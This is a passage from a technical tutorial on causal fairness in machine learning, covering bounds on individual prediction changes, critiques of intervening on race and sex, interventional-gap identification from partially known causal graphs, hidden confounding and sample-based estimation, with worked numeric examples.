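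### How many individual predictions can change

For yes/no predictions, the positive rates under the two interventions limit how many people's predictions could differ between them. *Individual Treatment Effect* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) derives limits of this kind for medical treatments, and the same argument applies here. Let p be the positive rate under do(A = 1) and q the rate under do(A = 0). If a share t of the population gets a positive prediction under both, then p − t get one only under do(A = 1) and q − t only under do(A = 0). The share whose prediction changes is therefore p + q − 2t.

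The share t cannot exceed the smaller of p and q. It also cannot be less than p + q − 1, because two groups that together make up more than the whole population must overlap. It follows that

|p − q| ≤ share whose prediction changes ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q).

With p = 0.50 and q = 0.48, the range is from 2% to 98%. The two extremes look like this:

| Prediction | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
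| Positive under both interventions | 48% | 0% |
| Positive only under do(A = 1) | 2% | 50% |
| Positive only under do(A = 0) | 0% | 48% |
| Negative under both interventions | 50% | 2% |

The interventional gap is 0.02 in both columns. The possible range for the share of individuals whose prediction changes with the sensitive attribute narrows when positive predictions are rare or nearly universal. Rates of 0.90 and 0.88 limit this share to between 2% and 22%, and rates of 0.04 and 0.02 limit it to between 2% and 6%.

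More data would not narrow these bounds. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that even a randomised trial cannot do so, because it shows each person's outcome under only one condition. The paper also notes that populations reach the extremes only in unusual circumstances, so 98% is a worst case rather than an estimate.

Splitting the population into groups can narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) bounds the share of people whom a change of treatment harms by working separately within groups that have the same characteristics. Suppose half the applicants have positive rates of 0.95 and 0.93 under the two interventions, and the other half have rates of 0.05 and 0.03. The overall rates are still 0.50 and 0.48, but predictions can change for at most 12% of the first half and 8% of the second, so the overall maximum falls from 98% to 10%. The characteristics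 that define the halves must not be descendants of A, because otherwise a person could move from one half to the other when A changes.

The share of people affected also depends on what the predictor does with its inputs. In the small model, setting A to 1 raises every test score by 1. An employer who hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5 would hire 31% under do(A = 0) and 69% under do(A = 1). Nobody loses an offer when A changes from 0 to 1, so the share affected equals the gap of 38 percentage points. If the employer instead hired everyone whose score is at least 1 away from 0.5 in either direction, the hiring rate would be 37.5% under both interventions. The gap would then be 0, yet 48% of applicants would get a different decision, with half of them gaining an offer and half losing one.

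### The objection that the condition protects only groups

Loftus and colleagues criticise interventional conditions with an even starker example. The prediction equals A for a randomly chosen half of the population and the opposite of A for the other half. The positive rate is 50% whichever value A takes, so the predictor passes with ε = 0, even though every person would get the opposite prediction if their race changed. Loftus and colleagues regard such a predictor as highly discriminatory because people commonly think of fairness as something owed to individuals.

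Comparing only people with the same X does not solve the problem if A affects X, because changing a person's A would also change their X. The comparison would be between different people who happen to have the same X.

In their favour, interventional conditions need weaker assumptions, which Loftus and colleagues themselves count as a clear advantage. A claim about individuals requires a joint distribution of two outcomes that nobody can observe together. Zuo and colleagues chose the interventional condition partly for this reason. They say it can be tested with observational data, whereas counterfactual fairness requires full knowledge of the structural functions. They also say their method does not extend to counterfactual fairness, because researchers do not yet know how to identify counterfactuals from a partly known causal graph.

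The objection is correct about what the condition leaves out, but counterfactual fairness does not supply the missing guarantee from evidence. In Silva's example, a person who assumes one noise term and a person who assumes two reach opposite conclusions about the same predictor, and no observation could show which of them is right. A user who wants an individual guarantee has to defend the structural functions on other grounds, such as knowledge of how the test works.

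### A tolerance for individuals

Russell, Kusner and colleagues, in *When Worlds Collide* (2017), relaxed counterfactual fairness with a tolerance of its own. Write f(X, A) for the predictor, and X(A←a) for the attributes a person would have if their A were a. The predictor satisfies (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness if

P(|f(X(A←a), a) − f(X(A←a′), a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ

for every x, every a and every other value a′. The probability reflects uncertainty about the person's background variables. If the data determine those variables exactly, δ is 0 and the condition simply says that nobody's prediction may change by more than ε.

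Limiting how much each individual's score can change is usually a stronger condition than limiting the change in the mean. If A has two values and every individual's score changes by at most ε, the two interventional means also differ by at most ε. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and larger changes are allowed with probability δ, the means differ by at most ε + δ. A small gap between the means does not guarantee small individual changes, as Loftus and colleagues' example shows. An individual tolerance also does not limit total variation. The earlier predictor whose scores all move from 0.49 to 0.51 satisfies the individual condition with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0, but the total variation distance between its two score distributions is 1.

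Russell and colleagues introduced the tolerance because experts disagree about causal models. Each additional model adds counterfactuals under which the predictor must be fair. If fairness must be exact, two models can be enough to rule out all but constant predictors. Averaging the predictors that are fair under each model would not work, because the average could be unfair under every model.

The method adds a penalty for each model whenever a person's prediction changes by more than ε, and increases the penalty weight until the change stays within ε for 95% of individuals under both models. The definition requires this for everyone, but a predictor can pass the check while exceeding ε for up to one person in twenty.

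In the first experiment, Russell and colleagues predicted first-year law-school grades from undergraduate grades and entrance-exam scores. They compared black and white students in a survey of more than 20,000 students at 163 US law schools. In one causal model, race shifted each measure by a fixed amount and the remainder was individual noise. In the other, a hidden variable representing knowledge also affected every measure. As ε fell, prediction error rose steadily from that of an unconstrained model towards that of a constant predictor. A larger δ allowed lower error at the same ε.

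The second experiment predicted reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida. The inputs included age, previous offences and COMPAS, a commercial score meant to indicate the risk of reoffending. Both causal models had hidden variables for juvenile and adult criminality, but one had additional arrows. Even at small values of δ, logistic regression and a three-layer neural network were clearly more accurate than a constant classifier, and they approached the accuracy of the unconstrained classifiers as ε grew. The neural network benefited more from a larger δ, until logistic regression caught up at δ = 0.5 and ε of about 0.13.

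These results show that a predictor can satisfy an individual tolerance under two causal models at once and still be useful. However, the guarantee is weak at the most accurate settings. With δ = 0.5, any person's prediction may change by more than ε with probability up to one half, and the bound on the mean gap is above 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1.

### People with the same inputs

The predictor 0.2(X − A) has a total gap of zero, but it gives applicants with the same test score different predictions if they differ in A. Whether this predictor or 0.2X counts as fair therefore depends on whether X is admissible.

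An example from Kusner and colleagues favours adjusting for A. A car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else, so an insurer who uses only the car's colour overcharges them. To avoid this, the insurer has to use race as well. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both colour and race removes the part of the preference that comes from race and leaves a measure of aggression.

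The adjustment is harder to defend when A also affects the outcome. In the small model, Y is 0.2X plus noise, so two applicants with a test score of 1 have the same expected job performance, whatever their A. The predictor 0.2(X − A) still ranks an applicant with A = 0 above one with A = 1, because the first reached the same score without the advantage of A = 1.

Silva defends such rankings with the example of a law-school applicant whose disability halves the time available for study. An applicant who gets the same grades as others despite the disability has shown more ability. But Silva concedes that the disability may continue to hold the student back after admission, and asks whether a favourable prediction really helps that student. Silva answers that institutions should share more of the burden of failure, for example through public funds that reduce how much a borrower from a disadvantaged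 group stands to lose.

A user who finds both arguments persuasive could limit both effects. For a predictor cX + gA, the total effect |c + g| and the direct effect |g| would each have to be at most ε. Since c = (c + g) − g, |c| can be at most 2ε. At ε = 0.05, the weight on the test score cannot exceed 0.1, half the weight in the best predictor. The only predictor with c = 0.1 is 0.1X − 0.05A, for which both effects are at the limit.

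### Whether anyone can coherently set sex or race

All these comparisons assume that "setting A to 1" has a definite meaning. Some critics deny this for race and sex. They doubt that the description of the experiment makes sense, which is a stronger objection than that nobody can run it.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider three views of race. If race is a set of inherited biological traits, one could imagine changing it and leaving the rest of the person the same, but science has discredited this view. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If history, political power and social hierarchy create racial categories, a person's race is not a separate property that a modeller can switch while holding everything else fixed. They conclude that the counterfactual method tends to commit its users to the biological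 view, usually without their noticing.

Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that the counterfactual model is the wrong tool for detecting discrimination in law and social science. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the criticism to causal graphs in 2020. A graph shows sex or race as a single node with arrows to other variables, but in their view many of those variables are part of what makes up that category. In the Berkeley admissions case, one might say that being steered towards certain subjects was part of what it meant to be a woman in that society. An arrow from sex to department would then misdescribe the relationship.

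Kasirzadeh and Smart write mainly about counterfactual fairness, but they extend their criticism to work by Kilbertus and colleagues, which Loftus and colleagues classify as purely interventional. The same problem arises for populations as for individuals, because do(A = 1) also requires someone to say what has changed.

Race has many aspects, and no single intervention obviously controls all of them, but it doesn't follow that no aspect of race can be a cause. Silva attributes this inference to critics and calls it "an old favorite zombie". Silva also quotes a remark that many statisticians who denied that race could be a cause had worked for the Educational Testing Service, which had an interest in saying that race does not cause anyone's test score. That interest may explain why some people held the view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

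A more constructive reply is to redefine the attribute being intervened on. According to Kasirzadeh and Smart, Kusner and colleagues suggested experiments on a single aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that a modeller still needs an account of race to say what a perception of it is. In *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022) develop the suggestion and answer much of this objection by requiring the modeller to state who perceives the attribute, when, and through what information.

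A model case is the well-known 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names on résumés and recorded how employers responded. The intervention is clear because the researchers carried it out. The experiment measures only the discrimination that names trigger, and a different signal, such as a postcode, might have produced a different result.

The timing of the intervention determines which variables A can affect. If the intervention happens when a recruiter first reads a résumé, it cannot alter the applicant's education, but it can alter a later interview score. An analyst who compares only applicants with equal interview scores may then miss discrimination in the interview.

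Redefining A also changes what the tolerance limits. Suppose A in the small model now stands for the sex a recruiter perceives, and applicants took the test beforehand. Perceived sex cannot affect an earlier test score, so the interventional gap of the predictor 0.2X falls from 0.2 to 0. Actual sex now affects both the test score and the recruiter's perception, as Z did in the first example. If the recruiter always perceives sex correctly, the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the two groups' average predictions, is still 0.2.

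For an automated system, the simplest intervention is to change only the recorded attribute, such as the entry for sex in a database. Anyone can run this test, but it detects only direct use of the attribute.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang argue that a narrow intervention suits many legal disputes, which concern the conduct of a particular employer, not everything that happened to an applicant earlier. They acknowledge that a late intervention misses earlier discrimination. The modeller can move it back, for instance to when a person enters college, to include effects on education. But the causal assumptions then become harder to justify, and the intervention covers so much of the person's life that it is again unclear what exactly has changed.

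## Computing the gap when the causal graph is only partly known

In the examples so far, we knew the direction of every arrow. In practice, a modeller usually has a table of data and a few firm beliefs, such as that a test score cannot change a person's sex. These often leave the direction of some arrows unknown, and the interventional gap can depend on those directions.

Even with only two variables, observational data may not determine the gap. The small model draws A first and then sets X = A + noise. The same data could arise in the opposite order, by drawing X from its overall distribution and then setting A to 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.5 − X)). Both procedures give the same joint distribution, so they can't be told apart from a sample of any size. But the predictor 0.2X has a gap of 0.2 if A affects X, and a gap of 0 if X affects A, because setting A then leaves X unchanged.

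### What data can settle

Many algorithms that learn causal graphs from data rely on conditional independence, meaning that two variables are unrelated once others are held constant. Take three variables A, X and T, where A and T affect each other only through X, if at all.

| Graph | A and T overall | A and T at a fixed X |
|---|---|---|
| A → X → T | related | unrelated |
| A ← X ← T | related | unrelated |
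| A ← X → T | related | unrelated |
| A → X ← T | unrelated | related |

The first three graphs imply the same pattern, so independence tests cannot separate them. The last one is different because two arrows meet at X. If either illness or poor teaching can lower a test score, then among people with low scores, those who had good teaching are more likely to have been ill. Two arrows that meet at a variable form a v-structure if no edge connects the variables they start from. Two DAGs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs*).

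DAGs that share the same pattern of independences form a Markov equivalence class. A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) represents the class, with an arrow for each edge that points the same way in every DAG and an undirected edge for each one whose direction varies. The CPDAG for the first three graphs above is A − X − T. Algorithms can direct more edges if the modeller assumes a particular form for the structural functions, such as additive noise, but these additional directions are only as reliable as that assumption.

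Background knowledge can orient more edges. If the modeller knows that A → X in the graph A − X − T, the other edge must be X → T, because T → X would create a v-structure that the data have ruled out. Applying four rules that Christopher Meek published in 1995 gives all the orientations that can be deduced this way, and the result is a maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph (MPDAG). MPDAGs include CPDAGs, which use no background knowledge, and DAGs, which have no undirected edges.

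Zuo and colleagues built such a graph from the school records of 395 mathematics students. They used an algorithm to learn a CPDAG over every attribute except the grade, then added the constraints that age affects which school a student attends and whether the student gets extra school support, and that no recorded attribute affects sex. In the resulting MPDAG, sex affects weekday drinking, weekend drinking, going out and study time. The other attributes are definitely not descendants of sex. Some edges still have no direction, including those between the mother's job and each parent's education.

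### Adding the prediction to the graph

The learned graph does not contain the prediction Ŷ, so Zuo and colleagues add it as a node with an arrow from every other variable. These arrows need no evidence, because the modeller computes Ŷ only from the recorded variables. An extra arrow from a variable that the predictor ignores does no harm.

An algorithm can't learn the enlarged graph from data before the predictor is trained, because the predictions don't exist yet. Theorem 4.1 makes learning it unnecessary. If a graph is an MPDAG whose class contains the true DAG, then enlarging it gives another MPDAG, whose class contains the true DAG with the same additions.

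This needs a proof because the new arrows might have triggered Meek's rules and directed some edges among the original variables, in which case the enlarged graph would not have been maximally oriented. The proof uses the known property that when a rule involves a variable with no outgoing arrows, it can direct only an edge connected to that variable. Since Ŷ has no outgoing arrows, the rules can direct only edges that end at Ŷ. A modeller can therefore learn the graph once and use it for every predictor they try.

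### When the data identify the gap

The intervention fixes a set of variables S, which consists of A and any admissible attributes. By Proposition 4.1, the distribution of Ŷ under do(S = s) can be identified from the data exactly when no undirected edge joins a variable in S to one outside it, regardless of any undirected edges elsewhere.

To compute the distribution, the modeller divides the variables into buckets. A bucket is a largest possible set of variables that undirected edges connect, directly or through one another. Every edge between two buckets has a direction, so the buckets have a causal order. If b₁, …, bₖ are the values of the buckets outside S, and v the values of all the variables, then

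f(ŷ | do(s)) = ∫ f(ŷ | v) f(b₁ | pa(b₁)) ⋯ f(bₖ | pa(bₖ)) db₁ ⋯ dbₖ,

where pa(b) stands for the values of a bucket's direct causes, with any that belong to S set to s. The first factor is the predictor itself. The modeller estimates the others from ordinary data, with the sampling error that this brings. In effect, the formula holds S at s, draws each bucket in turn given its causes, and passes the results to the predictor.

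For a worked example, let A be sex and add a third variable to the small model, T, which measures how much job training a person has had. Given A = a, let X be normal with mean a and T normal with mean 0.8a. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Nobody knows whether training raises test scores or people with high scores get more training, so the graph has the arrows A → X and A → T and the undirected edge X − T. Two sets of equations fit the data equally well:

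If X → T: T = 0.5X + 0.3A + noise
If T → X: X = 0.5T + 0.6A + noise

Suppose the employer uses the predictor Ŷ = 0.04X + 0.1T. If nothing is admissible, the intervention fixes only A, and both edges at A have a direction. X and T form a single bucket with A as its cause, so the formula becomes

f(ŷ | do(a)) = ∫∫ f(ŷ | a, x, t) f(x, t | a) dx dt.

The mean prediction is 0.04a + 0.1 × 0.8a = 0.12a, so the gap in means is 0.12. The direction of the edge X − T doesn't matter because the formula uses only the joint distribution of X and T given A.

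If the test score X is admissible, the intervention also fixes X, so the edge X − T connects a fixed variable to a free one. If X → T, the mean of training T is 0.5x + 0.3a, and the gap is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If T → X, fixing the score doesn't affect training, so the mean of T stays at 0.8a and the gap is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. At a tolerance of 0.05, the predictor passes if X → T and fails if T → X.

| Admissible | Do the data identify the gap? | Gap if X → T | Gap if T → X |
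|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| X | no | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| T | no | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| X and T | yes | 0 | 0 |

Whether the gap can be identified from the data therefore depends partly on which attributes are admissible. If nothing in the data affects the sensitive attribute A, as with sex, every edge at A points outwards, and the gap is always identifiable when no attributes are admissible. The gap may not be identifiable when only some attributes are admissible, or when other variables could affect A.

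A predictor may meet the tolerance even when the condition fails. If T is admissible, the predictor's exact gap is unknown, but it is below 0.05 whichever way the edge runs. The condition also concerns the graph rather than a particular predictor, so it can fail even when a predictor's gap is known exactly. If X is admissible, a predictor that uses only X has a gap of 0 for either direction of the edge.

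### Averaging over the possible directions

When nothing is admissible, the formula of Zuo and colleagues assumes that no undirected edge touches the sensitive attribute. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* describes their method as making this assumption, but they also have a fallback for other cases. They list every valid combination of directions for the undirected edges that join fixed variables to free ones. The gap is identifiable from the data under each combination, and the training objective uses the average of these gaps.

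This can matter when the sensitive attribute is disability. The three variables and the predictor stay the same, but A is now 0 for people with a disability and 1 for everyone else. A disability may lower a person's test score or limit their access to training. A low score or a lack of training may also push people into dangerous work, which can cause a disability. If both edges at A are undirected, but everybody took the test before the training, so that X → T, three possibilities remain.

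| Direct causes of A | Calculation | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.12 |
| X | 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.03 |
| X and T | A affects neither input | 0.00 |

T cannot be the only cause, because A → X → T → A would be a cycle.

The average gap is 0.05, so the predictor just meets a tolerance of 0.05. The maximum gap is 0.12, more than twice the tolerance. If neither test scores nor training affects disability, 0.12 is the true gap and the predictor violates Definition 3.1.

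Definition 3.1 limits the gap in the true model, and an average over the three possible models, most of which are false, does not bound that gap. The average would make sense for a user who considers the three equally likely and wants to limit the expected gap. But all three fit the data equally well, and equal fit is not a reason to assign them equal probabilities.

An average can also fall when the modeller knows less. Without the information that the test came first, a fourth possibility is that T is the only cause of A, which gives a gap of 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024. This lowers the average from 0.05 to about 0.044, so the predictor would meet a tolerance of 0.045 that it failed before. The average also depends on whether it is taken over the possible sets of causes or over DAGs. The four possibilities correspond to six DAGs, since the edge between X and T can run either way if A has neither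 or both of them as causes. Averaging over the six DAGs gives 0.049. The maximum is 0.12 in each case, and adding a possibility can never lower it.

Zuo and colleagues tested averaging on four simulated ten-variable graphs, which had 2, 4, 2 and 9 valid combinations of directions. At equal levels of unfairness, predictors trained on the average were not necessarily less accurate than those trained on the true graph. Zuo and colleagues suggest this may be because the two training methods penalise different measures of unfairness. If so, the comparison does not show that averaging keeps the true gap small. Four graphs are also few to generalise from.

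If test scores and training both affect disability, the predictor's true gap is already 0, and any change made to reduce the maximum lowers accuracy without reducing the true gap. Still, the claim that the gap is at most ε is justified only if it holds for every causal graph that remains possible. If the maximum seems too cautious, the remedy is to find evidence that rules out the graph that produces it.

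### Finding the possible causes of A

Listing every DAG in a class quickly becomes impractical. If undirected edges join every pair of ten variables, the class contains 10! = 3,628,800 DAGs. But A has only 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of parents (direct causes), and when no variable is admissible, the parents are all one needs to know about the DAG to compute the gap.

This is because any non-causal association between A and the prediction must enter A through one of its parents. The parents therefore form an adjustment set, a set of variables that removes this association once the modeller accounts for it. If Z is the set of parents, then

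P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a)) = Σ P(Ŷ = y | A = a, Z = z) P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over the values z. The formula compares people with the same values of the parents and then weights the results by how common those values are in the whole population. In the disability example with X as the only parent, people with equal test scores differ in T by 0.3 on average between the two groups, which gives the gap of 0.03.

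Li and colleagues use this to search only the part of the graph around A. They take the variables joined to A by undirected edges, choose a subset to be its parents, and make the rest its children. Any variable that already has an arrow into A is a parent in every case. They then test whether the subset is possible.

- In a CPDAG, the new arrows must not create a v-structure at A. This amounts to checking that an edge joins every pair of variables in the subset.
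- In an MPDAG, the new arrows must also not create a directed triangle. No variable that becomes a child of A may have an arrow into a member of the subset.

A subset is a possible parent set if and only if it passes. In the graph X − A − T, with no edge between X and T, the subset {X, T} fails because X → A ← T would be a v-structure. A can therefore have no parents, X alone or T alone. In the disability example, {T} fails the triangle test because of the arrow from X to T.

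The method then trains the predictor against the worst case among the possible parent sets. For each set, Li and colleagues estimate how much setting A changes each individual's prediction, then average over all individuals the amount by which the change exceeds a threshold C in either direction. They use the largest of these averages, rather than the largest gap, to measure the worst case.

If the individual estimates are right and the average excess is e, the gap in means under that parent set is at most C + e. The gap can be within C even when the average excess is positive, because individual changes in opposite directions can cancel in the mean. A penalty of this kind can therefore change a predictor that already satisfies the population condition.

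### How often the search succeeds

A worst case is informative only if the true parent set is among the possibilities. The test guarantees this when the graph is correct, but an algorithm has to learn the graph first. Li and colleagues measured the result in simulations with 1,000 observations per dataset, giving the algorithm a random share of the true arrows as background knowledge. Precision is the share of the method's findings that were correct, and recall is the share of what it should have found that it actually found.

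| Share of true arrows supplied | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.438 | 0.265 |
| 10% | 0.438 | 0.265 |
| 20% | 0.466 | 0.274 |
| 30% | 0.580 | 0.329 |
| 40% | 0.642 | 0.353 |
| 50% | 0.742 | 0.400 |

Without background knowledge, the search missed almost three quarters of what it should have found. Even with half the arrows supplied, it missed 60%. Results also varied widely across datasets, with standard deviations of more than 0.4 for precision and about 0.35 for recall. The maximum over an incomplete list can be too small. If the search in the disability example missed the possibility that A has no parents, the reported worst case would be 0.03 when the true gap might be 0.12.

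The evidence is mixed on how much these errors matter. Zuo and colleagues compared learned and true graphs in simulations with 10 and 20 variables, found similar trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, and concluded that their method was robust. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* reports a larger difference. Its figures below come from simulations with linear equations and give the remaining gap as an MMD distance, so they are not in the same units as a tolerance on probabilities.

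| Method | 15 variables, true graph | 15 variables, learned graph | 45 variables, true graph | 45 variables, learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.018 | 0.040 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.019 | 0.069 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* | 0.021 | 0.060 | 0.013 | 0.020 |

With 15 variables, learning the graph instead of using the correct one made the average gap about three to six times as large, depending on the method. All three methods did well with the correct graph, so improving graph learning may help more than improving how the possibilities are combined.

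### Grouping variables into clusters

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* tries to reduce these errors by learning a simpler graph. The user sorts the variables into clusters. One cluster has an arrow to another if a variable in the first directly affects a variable in the second. The algorithm then learns a CPDAG over the clusters, without learning the structure inside them.

Comparing clusters instead of individual variables requires fewer tests, because 45 variables make 990 pairs while 15 clusters make 105. The algorithm may also have to test each pair for independence given many subsets of its neighbours. The number of subsets doubles with each additional neighbour, and a cluster has fewer possible neighbours than a variable does. Running fewer tests also reduces mistakes. At a 1% significance level, testing 990 unrelated pairs once each would wrongly report about ten relationships, while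 testing 105 would wrongly report about one.

Clustering can increase the number of subsets, because three variables with two neighbours each can form a cluster with six neighbours. It helps most when there are far fewer clusters than variables and few connections between clusters.

The user must also choose an admissible partition, meaning one that creates no directed cycle among the clusters. (The term is unrelated to admissible attributes.) Suppose test scores affect training, and training affects promotion. If the user puts test scores and promotion in one cluster and training in another, arrows run in both directions between the two clusters, so the partition is inadmissible. Grouping test scores with training instead avoids the cycle.

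Grouping variables by when they were measured is one way to avoid cycles, but a user studying fairness might want to treat sex and disability as one sensitive cluster. If sex affects test scores and test scores affect disability, that cluster would be both a cause and an effect of test scores.

In tests with deliberately inadmissible partitions, the method lost its advantage in the smallest simulations, where its remaining gap was 0.072 and that of Li and colleagues' method was 0.064. With 15 clusters, its gap of 0.027 was still the smallest among the practical methods. This suggests that the method can tolerate some violations of admissibility, although the theory no longer guarantees a correct graph.

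Clusters also hide information that the parent test relies on. If single variables X and Y both affect Z, then holding Z fixed makes X and Y related, but if Z is a cluster, X and Y may affect different, unconnected variables inside it and so remain unrelated. The learned graph therefore has labels that record how holding the middle cluster fixed affects the relationship between the outer two. Two clusters without an edge between them can both be parents of A if the label shows that holding A fixed never makes them related.

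The parents alone do not always make a valid adjustment set, because paths inside clusters can connect variables that look separate from outside. When they do not, the algorithm adds more clusters. If it still cannot find a valid set, it splits the clusters responsible into single variables and learns the graph again. In the extreme case, this leads back to the full graph over all variables.

Finally, for each adjustment set, the method adds up the discrepancies between all pairs of sensitive values at all settings of the admissible attributes, then takes the largest of these sums. No discrepancy can be negative, so if the largest sum is small, every discrepancy is small. An average over orientations does not guarantee this. Some of the denser simulations had as many as 64 adjustment sets, so one set among many can determine the maximum.

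### Causes that nobody recorded

All three methods assume that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. Zuo and colleagues also assume that there is no selection bias. Li and colleagues leave hidden variables to future work, and *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* lists the absence of hidden variables as its first assumption.

The assumption can fail even when nothing affects A. In the example where A is sex and X is admissible, suppose the test came before the training. The modeller directs the edge as X → T, calculates a gap of 0.03 and concludes that the predictor meets a tolerance of 0.05. But test scores may have no effect on training, and the two may be related only because family income raises both. Fixing the test score would then leave training unchanged, and the true gap would be 0.08. If the data don't include income, they look the same in both cases.

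Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) study this problem in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, using the prediction of prison sentences as an example. The data may include a defendant's race, offence and criminal history but not housing, family background or birthplace. If such hidden factors matter, the data do not determine the effect of race, and a single estimate of it is biased. The paper replaces this estimate with a lower and an upper bound.

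The bounds depend on a sensitivity parameter, Γ, which limits how strong the hidden confounding can be. If A has two values and there are no other variables to adjust for, Γ = 1 means that hidden characteristics have the same distribution in both groups, and Γ = 1.1 means that no hidden characteristic is more than 1.1 times as common in one group as in the other.

Suppose half the population has A = 1, nothing is admissible, and a predictor gives a positive result to 50% of people with A = 1 and 48% of people with A = 0. Without hidden confounding, the gap is 0.02. The positive rate under do(A = 1) also depends on how often the people who now have A = 0 would get a positive result if they had A = 1, which nobody can observe. If their hidden characteristics were the same as those of the other group, that rate would be 50%.

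With Γ = 1.1, positive and negative results can each be rarer than 50% by a factor of at most 1.1. The missing rate therefore lies between 50%/1.1 = 45.5% and 100% − 50%/1.1 = 54.5%. Averaging it with the observed 50% for the other half of the population gives a range of 47.7% to 52.3%. The same steps give the range under do(A = 0).

| Γ | Positive rate under do(A = 1) | Positive rate under do(A = 0) | Difference |
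|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 48% | 0.02 |
| 1.05 | 48.8% to 51.2% | 46.9% to 49.2% | −0.004 to 0.043 |
| 1.1 | 47.7% to 52.3% | 45.8% to 50.4% | −0.026 to 0.065 |
| 2 | 37.5% to 62.5% | 36% to 61% | −0.235 to 0.265 |

The interventional gap is the absolute value of the difference, so its upper bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the interval. At a tolerance of 0.05, the data support the claim of fairness for Γ = 1.05 but not for Γ = 1.1. Refuting the claim would require a lower bound on the gap above 0.05. At Γ = 1.1 the interval contains 0, so the lower bound is 0 and the data do not refute the claim either.

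Schröder and colleagues work with a fixed graph and bound three quantities other than the interventional gap: the direct effect of the sensitive attribute, its effect through recorded intermediate variables, and the association that comes from non-causal paths. These quantities involve nested counterfactuals, such as a person's outcome with one race but the criminal history they would have had with another. They must be broken down into effects of single interventions before the sensitivity model can be applied. When no variables are admissible, the interventional gap already compares single interventions, so it does not need this step.

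The weak point is the choice of Γ, which the user must base on knowledge of the field or on rules of thumb, because observational data cannot show how common an unrecorded characteristic is. A user can avoid committing to one value by reporting the Γ at which the upper bound reaches the tolerance. In the example, this value is about 1.065. Although the estimate looked comfortably below the tolerance, the result is fragile, because a hidden characteristic only 6.5% more common in one group could be enough to bring the gap to 0.05.

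When the graph is also uncertain, the user can compute an interval for each possible graph and compare the largest upper bound with ε. This works only if one of the graphs has the right arrows among the recorded variables. Hidden causes can also make all the graphs wrong, because an algorithm that assumes there are none will represent the association they create as an edge between two recorded variables. In the family income example, the graphs with X → T and T → X are both wrong.

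## Estimating the gap from a finite sample and testing it against epsilon

The formulas in the previous section require the joint distribution of the recorded variables, but in practice the modeller has only a sample from it, sometimes a small one. This section explains how to estimate the gap from such a sample and how much data it takes to show that the gap is below ε, assuming the causal graph and the adjustment set are given.

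### Simulating people under each intervention

To estimate the gap, Zuo and colleagues first use the real records to fit a model of each bucket of variables given its direct causes. They then simulate people under do(A = a) and under do(A = a′), drawing one bucket at a time as in the formula from the previous section, and compare the predictor's outputs for the two sets.

In most of the simulations, the fitted models are normal distributions. For real data, they are frequency tables for discrete variables and, for continuous ones, mixture density networks, which are neural networks that output a weighted combination of normal curves.

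Simulating more people adds no information about the real population. Suppose a modeller fits the small model to 200 people with A = 0 and 200 with A = 1. The estimated gap of the predictor 0.2X has a standard error of 0.02, because the difference between the group means is estimated from only 400 test scores. Simulating a million people under each intervention removes the randomness of the simulation but does not reduce this error.

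Zuo and colleagues had loan records for 3,413 borrowers aged 23 and 1,126 aged 30, and they simulated 4,539 borrowers at each age. Treating the simulated borrowers as observations would be an easy mistake, and it would understate the standard error. For yes/no predictions near 50%, it would give 0.010, whereas comparing the real records gives 0.017. A sounder method is to resample the original records many times, refit every density each time, and see how much the estimated gap varies.

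Fitting a density of the wrong shape causes an error that more data will not remove. Suppose test scores are standard normal under do(A = 0), but under do(A = 1) half the population scores −1 and half scores 1. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so a modeller who fits normal curves will find no difference between them. An employer who hires everyone scoring at least 0.9 would hire 18% under do(A = 0) and 50% under do(A = 1), so the true gap is 0.32, but the estimated gap is 0. The misfit would not affect an estimate of the mean gap for the prediction 0.2X, because that gap depends only on the mean score.

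Zuo and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing results from fitted densities with results from the true equations, and found little difference. Their linear simulations are an easy test because the noise was normal, so the fitted curves had the right shape. The non-linear simulations, which used functions such as sine and the hyperbolic tangent, are more reassuring. Nobody knows the true equations for the student records, so they plotted simulated values against real ones. The plots cover school, address, internet access and travel time. None of these descends from sex in their graph, so the plots don't show how well the method reproduces the differences that sex causes.

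### Reweighting the people in the data

The other method uses real people and weights each person with A = a by 1/P(A = a | Z), where Z is the adjustment set. People whose value of A is unusual given Z get more weight, which removes the association between A and Z.

The teacher-firing example from the first section illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose we have a sample of 1,000 teachers, half in each type of neighbourhood, and want to estimate the firing rate if every class started low.

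| Neighbourhood | Teachers with low classes | Fired | Weight | Weighted teachers | Weighted firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 400 | 4 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 5 |
| Rich | 100 | 25 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 | 125 |

The weighted rate is 130 out of 1,000, or 13%, which matches the interventional rate calculated earlier. The modeller does not need to model the predictor's other inputs, because the sample already contains each person's actual values for them.

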